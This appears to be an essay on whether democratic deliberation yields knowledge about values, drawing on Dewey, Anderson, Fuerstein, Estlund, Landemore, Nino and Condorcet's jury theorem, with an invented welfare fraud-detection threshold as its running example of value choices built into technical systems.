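# Democratic Deliberation as a Source of Knowledge about Values, and Channels for Dissent in Technical Systems

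## What it means to know something about values

Democratic deliberation is discussion in which people give one another reasons, and may change their views, before they make a collective decision. Philosophers have defended it on the grounds that it shows respect for the participants, lets people air grievances and builds mutual understanding. Some also argue that it helps a community find out things it would otherwise not know, and several of them count values among those things. Estlund and Landemore (2018), in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*, find antecedents of this position in Rousseau, John Stuart Mill and John Dewey, and date its modern statement to a 1986 article by the political philosopher Joshua Cohen.

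More recent work applies the argument to technical systems. Software that screens benefit claims or ranks job applicants contains choices about what matters, and the people affected seldom made those choices. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006) that dissent is part of how a democracy learns. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz drew on her work to argue that developers should give a system's stakeholders ways to object to its design. Whether such objections express knowledge or only preferences depends on what there is to know about values.

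### Facts, interests and what is worth pursuing

A value judgment is a judgment that something is good, right or worth pursuing, not merely a liking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates the difference with ice cream. A child who shouts with delight at an ice cream cone, or who says she likes ice cream, is expressing a liking. A value judgment arises only when someone asks whether to eat it. An adult who cannot digest lactose may love ice cream, notice that her stomach aches after eating it, trace the ache to its cause and conclude that ice cream is not good for her. Her interest, meaning what makes her life go better or worse, was always distinct from her liking, and for a time she misjudged it.

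Public discussion might therefore reveal three different kinds of thing: facts about a policy's consequences, the interests of the people it affects, and what is worth pursuing. A remark by the American pragmatist John Dewey (1859–1952) helps to separate them. His book *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) defended participatory democracy against sceptics such as Walter Lippmann, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy* explains. He wrote that the wearer of a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it.

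Why the shoe pinches and whether stretching the leather would help are questions about causes and consequences, and ordinary people can help answer them. Herzog (2022) observes in *Citizen knowledge* that social policy needs insight into the causes of poverty, which may come from statistical analysis or from the testimony of affected citizens. But a trained investigator can often establish such facts without public debate, and Dewey was content to leave this kind of inquiry to experts. He asked only that citizens be able to judge how the experts' findings bear on common concerns.

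The pinch itself is the easiest case for the view that discussion yields knowledge. The shoemaker has little access to it except through the wearer, so even a skilled shoemaker who never asks will keep making bad shoes. Dewey similarly thought that as governing experts become a separate class, they lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. The wearer has situated knowledge, which people possess because of their social position, work or experience. This knowledge is fallible, as the ice cream case shows, and someone who has worn tight shoes since childhood may take the discomfort for granted. Still, the wearer usually has the best evidence available, and she can roughly check it by trying the altered shoe.

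Knowing what is worth pursuing is the hardest case. Each wearer is an authority on how their own shoes fit, but that doesn't settle whether comfort should count for more than looks, or whether the shoemaker should keep one customer waiting to relieve another's slight discomfort. Nobody has the same authority over the whole town's priorities. Trying a policy out may not help much either, because people who disagree about what matters are likely to disagree about whether the results are good. Dewey was more hopeful because he took a value judgment to be a prediction about what people will value once they have acted on it. If he was right, learning what is worth pursuing is much closer to learning about people's interests.

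### Deliberation, aggregation and correct decisions

Deliberation differs from aggregation, which combines people's existing votes, ratings or preferences by a rule, without discussion, as when a restaurant's star ratings are averaged. In politics the two usually go together. Peter, in *The Epistemology of Deliberative Democracy*, points out that discussion is less likely to end in consensus as the citizenry grows, so some form of vote is still needed even after long debate. For her, the difference lies in what justifies the result. Deliberative democrats treat the way discussion changes people's preferences or beliefs as crucial to the decision's legitimacy, while defenders of the aggregative conception do not.

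Calling a decision correct, rather than popular or fair, requires an independent standard, which is a measure of correctness that does not depend on the procedure that produced the decision. A criminal trial has such a standard because the defendant either committed the crime or did not, so a jury that follows every rule can still convict the wrong person. A lottery does not, because the draw alone determines who wins. Estlund and Landemore recount that Cohen's 1986 article made an independent standard the first element of his account of voting. In that account, votes express beliefs about which policies meet the standard, and people adjust those beliefs in light of what others believe.

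Estlund and Landemore allow that the standard may be an objective truth about facts or morality, or something more local that depends on a particular culture and time. They also distinguish discovering truths from achieving good results. A procedure might tend to produce good decisions without anyone learning anything, for instance because rival selfish interests cancel out when votes are counted. That would be a good reason to keep the procedure, but it would not make it a source of knowledge for the participants.

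Dissent is expressed disagreement with a proposed or existing decision, or with the grounds for it. How much others can learn from a dissenter about values depends on which of four positions is right:

- Deliberation tests values, because people can treat a value judgment as a hypothesis, act on it together and learn from the results whether to keep it.
- Deliberation tracks values, because some decisions are right by an independent standard and discussion makes a group more likely to reach them.
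- Deliberation settles values, because the group had no right answer to find until a fair discussion produced one.
- Deliberation does none of these, and whatever makes it worth having lies elsewhere.

Dewey and Anderson think that deliberation tests values, a view known as experimentalism. Cohen and Estlund think that it tracks them, though Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, claims only that democracy is modestly reliable and sees no hope of making it a supreme device for solving political problems. Festenstein, in *Does Dewey have an epistemic argument for democracy*, lists critics who reject any defence of democracy as a source of knowledge: followers of Hannah Arendt and of John Rawls, who keep truth and politics apart for different reasons; agonists, who see politics as a lasting contest; and egalitarian proceduralists, who defend democracy because its procedures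 treat citizens as equals.

The positions differ most clearly on disagreement that survives a long discussion. If a correct answer exists and the majority has found it, the remaining dissenters are wrong. Peter objects to classifying people this way in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*. She argues that sustained engagement with opposing views may clarify matters that nobody yet understands well, and that a theory that gives so much weight to correctness has trouble explaining how. She adds that some philosophers, including Anderson, turned to Dewey's experimentalism for this reason. Those who think that discussion settles values hold that persistent dissenters have lost a decision but were not mistaken about anything.

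### A value commitment in a fraud detector

A value commitment is a choice about what matters, and how much, that designers build into a technical system. Dobbe and colleagues instead use "commitment" to mean a pledge that developers make to stakeholders about how a system will operate. Designers can make a value commitment without pledging anything, and they may not notice that they have made one.

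In an invented example, a welfare office pays benefits to 10,000 people, of whom 200 commit fraud. A program gives every claimant a risk score, and the office investigates everyone whose score passes a threshold. The office can choose a strict threshold or a lenient one.

| | Strict | Lenient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the program flags | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Fraudulent claimants among them | 120 | 80 | 40 |
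| Innocent people among them | 380 | 120 | 260 |

The strict threshold finds 40 more frauds and puts 260 more innocent people under investigation, or 6.5 for each extra fraud found. The average over everyone it flags is a little over three innocent people for each fraudulent one (380 to 120), which understates the ratio for the last 40 frauds.

Let *v* be the value of finding one more fraud, measured in units of the harm done by investigating one innocent person. The strict threshold is better only if 40*v* is greater than 260, that is, if *v* is greater than 6.5. An office that adopts the strict threshold acts as if *v* were at least 6.5, and one that adopts the lenient threshold acts as if *v* were at most 6.5. This is true even if nobody in the office discussed the matter and the program was simply left on its supplier's default setting.

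No data set contains *v*. More data could improve estimates of the sum lost to a typical fraud or the hours an investigation takes, but it would not show how much a month of worry and late rent should weigh against money recovered for the public. The calculation also treats all innocent claimants alike. If most of the additional 260 were people with irregular wages, who already struggle to document their income, some citizens would judge the harm to be worse than they would from the number alone.

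The office thus faces questions of all three sorts. An analyst can supply the counts. Claimants who have been investigated know what it did to them, which bears on their interests. Whether sparing 260 people an investigation matters more than catching 40 frauds is a question about what is worth pursuing, and neither the counts nor the claimants' accounts settle it.

Suppose the office holds a meeting at which former suspects describe their investigations, other citizens explain how fraud affects their trust in the scheme, and several people change their minds about the threshold. Someone who believes that deliberation tracks values will think the participants have probably moved closer to the right *v*. Someone who believes that deliberation settles values will think the meeting has given the office a *v* it may now act on. An experimentalist will want to run the new threshold for a year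 and hear the reports. A sceptic may agree that the participants know much more about each other's lives but deny that they know any more about *v*.

### Error challenges and value challenges

An error challenge is an objection that a system misapplied its own rules or used wrong data. In the invented office, a claimant might discover that her file contains another woman's wages, which raised her score. A value challenge is an objection to the rules, aims or trade-offs themselves. A claimant whose file is accurate might argue that nobody should investigate 6.5 innocent people to find one more fraud.

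These objections need different reviewers. A clerk with access to the wage records can correct the wrong wages, which changes one file. Only someone with authority over the whole program can change the threshold, and doing so changes the odds for all 10,000 claimants.

The difference matters most to the 380 innocent people whom the strict threshold flags. Many of them may have no error to report, because their data are right, the program computed their scores as intended, and the office knew in advance that about three-quarters of the people above the threshold would be innocent. An appeals officer who is allowed to consider only claims of error will have to tell them, accurately, that the system worked as designed.

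Some complaints are harder to classify. Suppose that the program raises the scores of people with irregular wages, and one of them objects. If she would withdraw her objection on proof that irregular wages predict fraud, she is disputing the office's facts, and better data can resolve the dispute. If she would still object because she thinks it wrong to treat the working patterns of poor people as grounds for suspicion, she is making a value challenge. Many factual errors together can also support a value challenge. Having to correct a hundred files in a month suggests that the office gave too little weight to accuracy when it approved the program.

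A channel for dissent is a formal route by which an objection reaches someone who must answer it and can change the system, so a suggestion box does not qualify. Contestability means that affected people can challenge a system and obtain a review. Affected people are all those whose lives the system changes, including those who don't use it, such as the children of a claimant under investigation. An office can handle challenges to its errors well but have no channel for objections to its aims.

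### Two sequences of stages

Anderson follows a democratic decision through discussion, a vote and an aftermath, in which the community learns from protests and later elections how the decision is working. A technical system instead goes through a period before deployment, a period in use and, if it does harm, a period afterwards. Dobbe and colleagues use a finer division from the OECD, which has four phases: design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring. These phases often repeat and need not come in that order.

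The political sequence does not map neatly onto the technical one. A vote has a date and the losers know that they lost, but nobody may ever have voted on a program's threshold. In the invented case, a parliament might debate and pass a law against benefit fraud years before a contractor sets the threshold, so that the program's whole life falls in the aftermath of that law. A claimant who voted for the party that passed it may be among those harmed by the strict setting. Legislators also decide once and then wait to see what happens, whereas a program applies its value commitment to every new claim, and engineers can change it from one month to the next without a new debate. A defeated minority can campaign and hope to win next time, but a claimant who lost her flat while the office investigated her needs a remedy of her own, which a better threshold next year will not provide.

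The timing of an objection limits both what objectors can know and what they can change. Before deployment, the office can easily move the threshold, but no claimant has yet experienced the program. Once it is running, claimants can describe the problems it causes them, but by then the office may have hired investigators and written budgets that assume the strict setting.

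## Dewey and Anderson: value judgments tested by acting on them

Dewey held that people learn whether something is worth pursuing by pursuing it and seeing whether they value what they get, and that argument alone cannot show them this. Elizabeth Anderson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Dewey's moral philosophy, applied this idea to whole democracies.

### From a blocked habit to a revised judgment

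Dewey used "valuing", or "prizing", to mean a liking or disliking that includes a tendency to act. On his account, people value most things without thinking about them, as when a baby turns towards a voice or a diner picks up a fork. Habits are a form of valuing too. A society may keep refusing a certain food long after everyone has forgotten why, and the refusal still feels right to people who have never examined it. For Dewey, "evaluating", or "appraising", a thing means asking whether it deserves to be liked.

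The question arises when a habit stops working because circumstances have changed, or when the customs of two groups conflict. The people involved feel uneasy before they can say what is wrong. The Encyclopedia's example is a walker on her way to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She could describe her problem as "I need to jump" or "I need a bridge," and which facts she looks for, such as the width of the ditch or a log lying nearby, depends on the description.

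She then tries out the possibilities in her head. Dewey called this thought experiment deliberation, although one person can do it alone. She pictures herself on the log and remembers her poor balance. The thought of falling frightens her, and the fear is part of how she assesses the plan, since Dewey believed that foresight influences conduct only if it stirs feelings. She may decide that the lake is not worth the risk. Her inquiry into the means would then have changed her end, which is why Dewey rejected the idea that people first fix their goals and then look for the best way to reach them.

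Her judgment is conditional: if I do this, certain consequences will follow, and I will value them. It combines a prediction about causes with a prediction about her own response, and either can turn out false. The log may break, or it may hold and she may find that the lake was not worth the fright.

People test a value judgment by acting on it. The Encyclopedia's shorthand for the hypothesis is "try it, you'll like it", but a moment's enjoyment doesn't confirm the judgment, which also covers wider consequences, including those for other people. Similarly, a connoisseur's liking is better evidence than a novice's, because the connoisseur has tried enough things of the same kind to be fairly sure that learning more about this one wouldn't spoil the enjoyment.

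If the results disappoint her, she can look for another way to the same end, give up the end, or conclude that she misdescribed the problem, as a doctor reconsiders a diagnosis when a treatment fails. She can also change how much weight she gives to considerations she still accepts. The Encyclopedia describes a man who usually buys cheap, durable suits and now needs one for job interviews. He can't rely on his usual priorities to choose it, because how much style should count depends on what the suit is for. The benefit office's *v*, the value of finding one more fraud, is a weight of this kind, so on Dewey's view the office cannot determine it from its past decisions alone.

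Dewey thought that whole societies revise their values in the same way. The philosopher Michael Fuerstein (2019), in *Epistemic Democracy Without Truth*, recounts Dewey's example of freedom. In the late eighteenth century, when overbearing monarchs were the main threat, it made sense to define freedom as the absence of interference. By the end of the nineteenth, many people found that having to earn a living in a market of mass production limited them more than monarchs did. Reformers proposed a new idea of freedom that called for redistribution and regulation, as a hypothesis about how to make life better. This idea was as provisional as the old one, because circumstances keep changing and people can't know how well they would have liked the alternatives they never tried.

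### Why dissent is part of the test

Someone who suspects that ice cream makes her ill can test this herself. But a policy's consequences fall on thousands of people who mostly never meet, and the official who chose it may feel none of them. Anderson's 2006 paper explains how a democracy can still learn from its policies. Its citizens must live in different circumstances, so that they notice different problems. They also need discussion to share what they notice, and ways to respond once a policy is in force, such as elections and protests. Anderson preferred Dewey's model to two mathematical theorems about group decisions because it gives all three features a role.

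Before a decision, dissenters contribute information that is scattered among people in different positions. They also help define the public interest. When enough people complain of a hardship that officials regard as private misfortune, it may turn out to be a common problem that a policy could address.

For the vote itself, Anderson favoured majority rule over consensus, even though unanimity looks like better evidence that a group has learned something. A group that insists on unanimity puts pressure on its last few objectors to give in, and if they do, they will find it awkward to criticise a decision they publicly accepted. Under majority rule, they can lose the vote and keep calling the decision a mistake, so everyone else knows that the doubt remains and roughly how many people share it.

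After the decision, opposition forces the majority to reconsider. Opponents have a strong incentive to search for a policy's failures, which the politicians who passed it mostly lack, and the prospect of an election makes the findings hard to ignore.

This argument holds even if the dissenters are wrong. A majority that silences the people it has outvoted may have chosen the best policy, but it has lost the evidence it needs to find out, like a chemist who throws away the readings that don't fit.

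### Firewood in India and Nepal

Anderson's main case comes from the economist Bina Agarwal's research on community forestry in India and Nepal, where village groups managed local forests and made rules about what people could take from them. Women did most of the gathering of firewood and fodder but made up less than 10 per cent of the groups' members. About half of the groups Agarwal surveyed banned the collection of fuel and fodder altogether. Women then had to find firewood elsewhere, and trips that had taken one to two hours took four to five.

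Some women defied the rules and went on collecting. In some places the groups then reconsidered and relaxed their bans. The women's dissent took effect through disobedience after the decision, because they had little part in the meetings where they might have objected earlier.

Much of what the groups had overlooked was factual. An investigator can establish how long the trips were and how many people broke the ban, and Agarwal documented the longer trips without belonging to any of the groups. The case shows that the groups made rules without information that mattered, but not that admitting women as members was the only way to get it.

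The women also had situated knowledge of how the lost hours affected the rest of their day, which concerned their interests. A group with these women as members would have been more likely to learn this without asking.

It is harder to say whether anybody learned anything about what is worth pursuing. One such question, much like the one about *v*, is how many hours of women's labour a recovering forest is worth. The men may have relaxed the bans because they came to think they had given women's time too little weight. Or they may have found the bans impossible to enforce and settled for rules that people would obey. Only the first would be moral learning, and the change in the rules fits both explanations equally well.

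The original mistake, however, may not have been only a lack of information. In a village, a man would probably notice that his wife was coming home with the firewood three hours later than she used to. If the men knew about the longer trips and closed the forests anyway, their mistake was to give that knowledge too little weight. Dewey would have expected this. Festenstein reads him as claiming that privilege narrows the outlook of those who enjoy it, because they are seldom challenged and come to believe self-serving explanations of why others are worse off. Women in the meetings would then have both supplied the missing figures and made the men justify their priorities to the people making the longer trips.

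### How a new practice changes the judges

Moral progress sometimes comes before broad agreement, which is awkward for the view that discussion drives it. Fuerstein's earlier paper *Democratic Experiments* (2016) gives the example of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling in which the US Supreme Court declared segregated schools unconstitutional. Reformers had argued their case and failed to persuade a large part of the country, but they obtained the power to make the change anyway. Officials carried out the ruling against massive opposition, which faded only over many years.

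Anderson's later work on the abolition of slavery in the British Empire, which Fuerstein discusses, offers one explanation. Before emancipation, many people assumed that former slaves would work no more than they needed to survive, but emancipation proved them wrong. Because the assumption rested largely on a belief that black people were naturally lazy, its failure also removed a reason for treating them as inferiors. Acting on the judgment that slavery was wrong therefore corrected a factual belief that the opposing moral judgment depended on.

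Fuerstein thinks that practice can also change people's emotions more directly. People judge moral questions partly through feelings such as sympathy and disgust. Those feelings depend on whom they know and on what terms, and law and custom strongly influence who meets whom as an equal. Someone who has never knowingly met a gay couple enters any debate about gay rights with feelings shaped by that lack of contact. Discussion alone will therefore often be too conservative, because existing arrangements have shaped how people respond to arguments against those arrangements. A new practice creates new relationships, which gradually change people's feelings. He supports this last step with psychological research, which finds that positive contact with members of another group tends to increase empathy with them and that friendships between groups tend to reduce hostile attitudes.

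Same-sex marriage is Fuerstein's central example. In Pew Research Center polls quoted in his 2019 paper, Americans opposed it by 60 per cent to 31 in 2004 and supported it by 61 per cent to 31 in 2019. He argues that rational arguments for equality had not changed since at least the 1960s, so they cannot by themselves explain why opinion moved when it did. But far more heterosexual Americans had come to have openly gay neighbours, colleagues and friends, some of them raising children. Experience also undermined the factual objection that the children of same-sex couples are at risk, a claim psychologists now widely reject.

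The polls are consistent with this account, but also with others. Two results fifteen years apart cannot separate the effect of living among married gay couples from the effects of television, younger voters replacing older ones, or the decades of campaigning that Fuerstein himself describes. They are better evidence that opinion followed some change in social life than that it followed the change in marriage law.

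If practices shape the feelings by which people judge them, perhaps people will come to endorse anything they live under for long enough. Fuerstein raises this problem by imagining a movement that made racial segregation even worse, creating more degrading relationships that might have made white Americans surer than ever that segregation was just. He replies that at least some of the people who suffer under a harmful practice are likely to recognise what is wrong, and if democratic rights let them speak, organise and win allies, they will tend to stop the practice from becoming generally accepted. Beneficial changes tend to last because they bring people into contact with others whose concerns they used to dismiss. He claims only that these are tendencies, which may take generations to have their full effect, and he doubts that any perfectly general argument links moral progress to better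 moral understanding.

This reply sensibly gives more weight to the complaints of those who are worst off than to the majority's feelings. But people who have lived with a harm all their lives may not recognise it as one, like the wearer who grew up in tight shoes, and a small group may see the harm clearly and still find no allies. Fuerstein's examples are also all changes that he already regards as progress, including the three he examines at length in *Experiments in Living Together* (Fuerstein, 2024): same-sex marriage, women's entry into the workforce and school desegregation. Such cases can illustrate the claim that good changes last and bad ones don't, but to test it he would also need to examine changes that most people now regret and ask whether the opposition to them survived and grew.

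Fuerstein calls these changes democratic experiments, although courts played a large part in several of them, because he uses "democracy" in Dewey's broad sense, for a society that distributes rights and power widely enough for an aggrieved minority to obtain a change. Majority voting and judicial review are both means to that.

### Whether the test assumes the values it is testing

Suppose the invented benefit office uses the strict threshold for a year and the results match the forecast, with 40 more frauds found and 260 more innocent people investigated. One citizen puts *v* at 10, so she counts 400 units of good against 260 of harm. Her neighbour puts *v* at 4 and counts 160 against 260. Both predicted these results, and each can claim the year confirmed her judgment. Ten more years of the same results would not bring them closer to agreement. The test looks circular if people must judge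 the outcome by the values in dispute.

Dewey granted part of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that reasoning about what to do has to stop at something a person simply holds dear, because otherwise nothing would guide it. He denied only that it must stop in the same place every time. Someone may rely on a value today and appraise it later, perhaps because of what happened when she relied on it. Scientists similarly trust an instrument while testing a theory and test the instrument at another time.

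This reply helps the two neighbours only if experience can change *v*, and sometimes it can. The first citizen's brother might spend eight months under investigation and lose his flat, and by the end of the year she might put *v* at 5. The strict threshold would then come out at 200 against 260, and she would oppose it even though the counts were exactly what she expected.

A critic will say that she has changed without learning anything. A Deweyan has to reply that her original figure contained a false prediction. She assumed she would still think catching the extra frauds was worth it once she knew what an investigation does to an innocent person, and she was wrong. If she had known about that harm from the start and still put *v* at 10, the year's trial might have refuted nothing.

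Fuerstein's 2019 paper sets out the Deweyan standard behind this answer: a decision is correct if it would give a wide range of citizens lasting satisfaction on reflection, once they were well informed and had lived with it. A whole electorate can be mistaken about that today. But the standard consists in people's own responses, so there is no right *v* apart from what they could come to endorse. Dewey's position thus partly agrees with both the view that deliberation tracks a standard and the view that people settle their values themselves.

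Even so, two towns might live for years with different thresholds, each satisfied with its own. Dewey could accept this because, as Festenstein notes, he did not assume that every problem has a determinate solution, and he expected people to keep disagreeing about policy even when they inquired well. He also treated the claims of right that people make on one another as a source of ethical evidence independent of satisfaction. These claims often conflict with what individuals want, and he offered no formula for deciding which should prevail. So an innocent claimant who says that the office has no right to treat her as a suspect may have a point even if nearly everyone else in her town is content. A year's trial may not show whether she is right, though it will show how many people share her view.

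### Whether Dewey had an argument for democracy

Even if experience tests value judgments, it doesn't follow that everyone should have a say in the testing. The historian Robert Westbrook and the philosopher Cheryl Misak doubt that Dewey ever justified this step. Westbrook, whom Festenstein quotes, could not find anything in Dewey's writings that deserved to be called "a logical argument for democracy". Misak credits Dewey with a conception of democracy as a source of knowledge but thinks he struggles to explain its value to a sceptic.

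Festenstein's response is to assemble an argument from remarks scattered through Dewey's work, and he is open about the fact that the reconstruction is his own. He finds four claims, each of which takes in the ones before it:

- Experts who want to serve the public need ordinary people to correct them, as the shoemaker needs the wearer.
- Hierarchy distorts what everyone in a society knows, including the people at the top.
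- Solving problems well requires experiment, and experiment requires openness to evidence and challenge from any quarter, for which democratic institutions and culture provide the best conditions.
- In the democratic ideal, people develop as individuals by sharing in the control of common affairs, so excluding some of them also holds back the development of the rest.

The claim about experiment is the best answer to Westbrook because it gives a reason to support democracy based on what inquiry needs. Its weak point is the move from openness to democracy, since a benevolent ministry might publish its data, invite complaints from everyone and revise its policies in response without holding an election.

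Fuerstein's 2019 paper suggests why such a ministry might still do badly. Experts tend to see the displacement of workers by machines as a loss of income, and some propose a universal basic income to replace it. They may overlook the purpose and company people found in their jobs. The ministry could ask about those things only if it knew they mattered, and officials whom nobody can remove may in time stop asking questions with unwelcome answers. This defence is plausible, and the forestry groups fit it. But it is a prediction about how institutions behave, so Dewey's argument for democracy depends on evidence about institutions as well as on his theory of inquiry.

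Misak's criticism is harder to answer. Festenstein acknowledges that the argument about experts applies only to an administrator who wants to know what people need. The democratic ideal also has force only for those who share it. Dewey admitted that a man may grow more capable as a burglar or a corrupt politician, and Festenstein does not think Dewey was trying to prove to such a man, from neutral premises, that he would do better as a democrat. Nothing in Dewey obliges a sceptic who is indifferent to other people's problems to help solve them.

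### An ideal of life that citizens may reject

In *A Farewell to Deweyan Democracy* (2011), the philosopher Robert Talisse objects mainly to this reliance on an ideal. Citizens of a free society disagree deeply about how to live, and many can reasonably reject Dewey's ideal of growth through shared inquiry. A nun, for example, may have vowed to obey a rule that she does not regard as a hypothesis to be tested. If public institutions exist to promote Deweyan growth, they impose on her an idea of the good life that she does not share.

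Talisse and Misak would rather build on Charles Sanders Peirce, an earlier pragmatist. They argue that anyone who believes something takes it to be true and so commits herself to answering evidence and objections, which she can do properly only in a society where people are free to raise them. The nun has beliefs too, so the argument applies to her whatever her ideal of life. But it establishes less than Dewey's argument, because it gives her a reason to keep listening to objectors without explaining why acting on a value judgment should be the way to test it.

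Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, concedes that Dewey's standard rests on liberal values. He mainly discusses the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who wants to define progress as a process of learning without saying in advance which outcomes are good. Fuerstein doubts that this can work. Opponents of immigration also say that they have learned from experience, and he can explain why he thinks they are mistaken only by appealing to facts and to substantive moral views. He takes Dewey's measure of progress to be what he calls deep satisfaction, a contentment that survives reflection, good information and sympathy with others, and he gives everyone's satisfaction equal weight. White nationalists have frustrations too, but a Deweyan would predict that their proposals would not survive accurate information and conversation on equal terms with the people they would exclude.

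The test therefore presupposes equality. Fuerstein accepts that, by this standard, Sweden ranks above Pakistan in its treatment of women, and he calls this a weak form of liberal hegemony. He replies to Talisse that anyone who finds Dewey's ideal of community too ambitious can replace it with a more modest principle of fair dealing between equals, such as John Rawls's idea of reciprocity.

That would probably satisfy the nun, who can treat her fellow citizens as equals without regarding her own life as an experiment. It would not satisfy someone who denies that her fellow citizens are her equals. Such a person will discount their reports, just as the men in the forestry groups may have discounted the women's hours, so a policy that fails them will look successful to her. Evidence about the policy is unlikely to change her mind until she takes their reports seriously. If Fuerstein is right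 about emotions, living with them on equal terms may eventually lead her to do so, but someone would have to introduce that practice over her objections.

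## The view that democratic majorities track an independent moral truth

Dewey judges a policy's success by how people would respond to it after living with it. Other philosophers hold that some political decisions are morally better than others regardless of what anyone decides or how anyone responds, and that democratic procedures find the better ones more often than rival arrangements do. If they are right, a town that has grown comfortable with persecuting a minority is wrong, and a lone dissenter who says so is correct even if she never persuades anybody.

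The claim that democratic procedures track moral truth needs its own defence, because right answers could exist even if majorities were bad at finding them. Its defenders disagree about how reliable democracy has to be and which alternatives it has to outperform.

### Cohen, Estlund, Landemore and Nino

Joshua Cohen's 1986 article replied to the political scientist William Riker, who had argued from the mathematics of voting that there is no coherent will of the people. With three options, for example, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C and a third C to A. As Schwartzberg (2015) recounts in *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges*, Cohen answered that Riker's argument works against people who define the general will as whatever majority voting produces, but that hardly anyone who believed in a general will had defined it that way. On the view Cohen found more plausible, which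 he took from Rousseau, voting is an imperfect procedure for identifying a common good that exists independently of the vote. An inconsistent set of votes would then be a failure of the procedure, much like a hung jury.

David Estlund argues that fairness alone gives people no reason to prefer an election to a coin toss, since a toss also treats everyone equally. He concludes that they must expect elections to do better than chance. But if only accuracy mattered, the wise should rule. In *Making truth safe for democracy* (1993), he notes that democrats are often tempted to avoid this conclusion by denying that there is any objective political truth for a few people to know. Estlund accepts that there is such truth but denies that knowing it entitles anyone to power, because reasonable citizens could object to any particular choice of rulers. His later formulation, which Peter quotes in *Pure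 Epistemic Proceduralism*, requires that a procedure be the best, or close to it, among those that beat a random choice, and that this justification be acceptable to every qualified point of view. A council of sages might fail the second requirement even if it were more accurate than an electorate.

Estlund's book *Democratic Authority* (2008) supports the claim that democracy beats chance by pointing to disasters such as famine and genocide, which are bad on every reasonable view. This approach is sensible because one can compare governments' records on such disasters without first settling what justice requires. Those records are weaker evidence of how well democracies decide questions on which reasonable views differ. An electorate that is good at avoiding famine may have no particular skill at deciding how to weigh an innocent claimant's distress against a detected fraud.

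Hélène Landemore makes the bolder claim that an inclusive democracy will tend to find better answers than any select few. She models democracy as a discussion open to everyone on equal terms, followed by a majority vote. She argues that a group solves problems well mainly because of its cognitive diversity, meaning that its members see problems differently and use different models of the world to predict events. Nobody can foresee which problems a country will face over the coming decades, so nobody can say in advance whose way of thinking it will need, and the easiest precaution is to include everyone. In passages quoted in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023), she adds that one more uninformed participant does no lasting harm, because discussion weeds out bad contributions and at worst takes longer. She favours replacing elected representatives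 with randomly selected citizens.

The Argentine legal philosopher Carlos Nino made the argument that applies most directly to values. In *The Constitution of Deliberative Democracy* (1996), he held that a moral principle is valid if everyone would accept it under ideal conditions of impartiality, rationality and knowledge of the facts. A person thinking alone might work out what such a principle requires, but she is likely to make mistakes because she knows her own interests far better than other people's and is inclined to favour them. Discussion among everyone affected reduces both problems, because others can tell her how a proposal would affect them and she has to offer reasons they could share. Nino therefore thought that such discussion, followed by a decision, was the most reliable guide to impartial answers. A majority vote is a substitute for the unanimous agreement that people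 rarely have time to reach.

Nino considered a vote good evidence only if the discussion before it was open and equal, since he did not think numbers alone make a decision impartial. He allowed judges to overrule majorities to protect those conditions and individual autonomy. His argument is strongest where partiality comes from ignorance and weaker where the majority understands what it is doing to the minority and doesn't much care.

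### Condorcet's jury theorem

None of these arguments says how much more reliable a group is than its members. The French mathematician Condorcet gave a formula for this in 1785. Suppose an odd number *n* of people vote on two options, one of which is correct, and each person has the same probability *p* of choosing it. The probability that the majority is right is

P(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

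where *k*, the number of correct votes, runs from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of picking *k* people out of *n*. With three voters and a *p* of 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648.

The theorem has three further conditions. Each voter's probability of being right, *p*, must be above one half, and each must vote for the option she believes to be correct. The votes must also be independent, meaning that once the correct answer is known, one person's vote doesn't help predict another's. If these conditions hold, the majority's reliability rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. If *p* is below one half and the other two conditions hold, the majority's reliability falls towards zero as the number of voters grows.

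| Each voter's chance of being right | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, votes independent | 0.648 | 0.753 | 0.979 |
| 0.45, votes independent | 0.425 | 0.367 | 0.156 |
| 0.6 on average, with a shared bias | 0.648 | 0.740 | 0.800 |

The last row is an invented case. Four times in five, voters have sound information and each is right with probability 0.7. One time in five, a false report reaches all of them and each is right with probability 0.2. Each voter's overall probability of being right is therefore the same as in the top row (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6). But when the false report circulates, most voters make the same mistake, so a majority vote of even a million people would be right only about 80 per cent of the time.

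Shared bias is a particular danger with moral questions, because people who grow up under the same institutions often absorb the same justifications for them. A million white voters in a segregated state did not form a million independent opinions on segregation. It is also hard to check *p*, the probability that a voter is right. Investigators sometimes learn years later, from new evidence, whether a jury convicted the right person, but an electorate can't discover in a comparable way whether it weighed liberty against security correctly. Anyone confident that *p* exceeds one half on such a question is already relying on a view about the answer.

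The theorem also does not support equal votes as such. If eleven experts are each right with probability 0.8, their majority is right with probability 0.988. This is slightly better than 101 ordinary voters at 0.6, though a thousand ordinary voters would do better than either group. Romaniega argues that, if accuracy is the goal, the theorem supports giving extra votes to better-informed people. Estlund can reject this because he requires a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view, but that requirement comes from his theory of legitimacy, not from the theorem.

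### A correct vote by everyone

The theorem applies only if voters are all answering the same question, and in politics they may not be. Suppose a town of 100 people votes on a rule allowing night deliveries to its shops. Sixty residents would get fresher bread in the morning, a benefit of 1 unit each. The other 40 live beside the loading bays and would lose sleep most nights, a harm of 5 units each. Everyone judges their own interest correctly and votes accordingly, so the rule passes 60 to 40.

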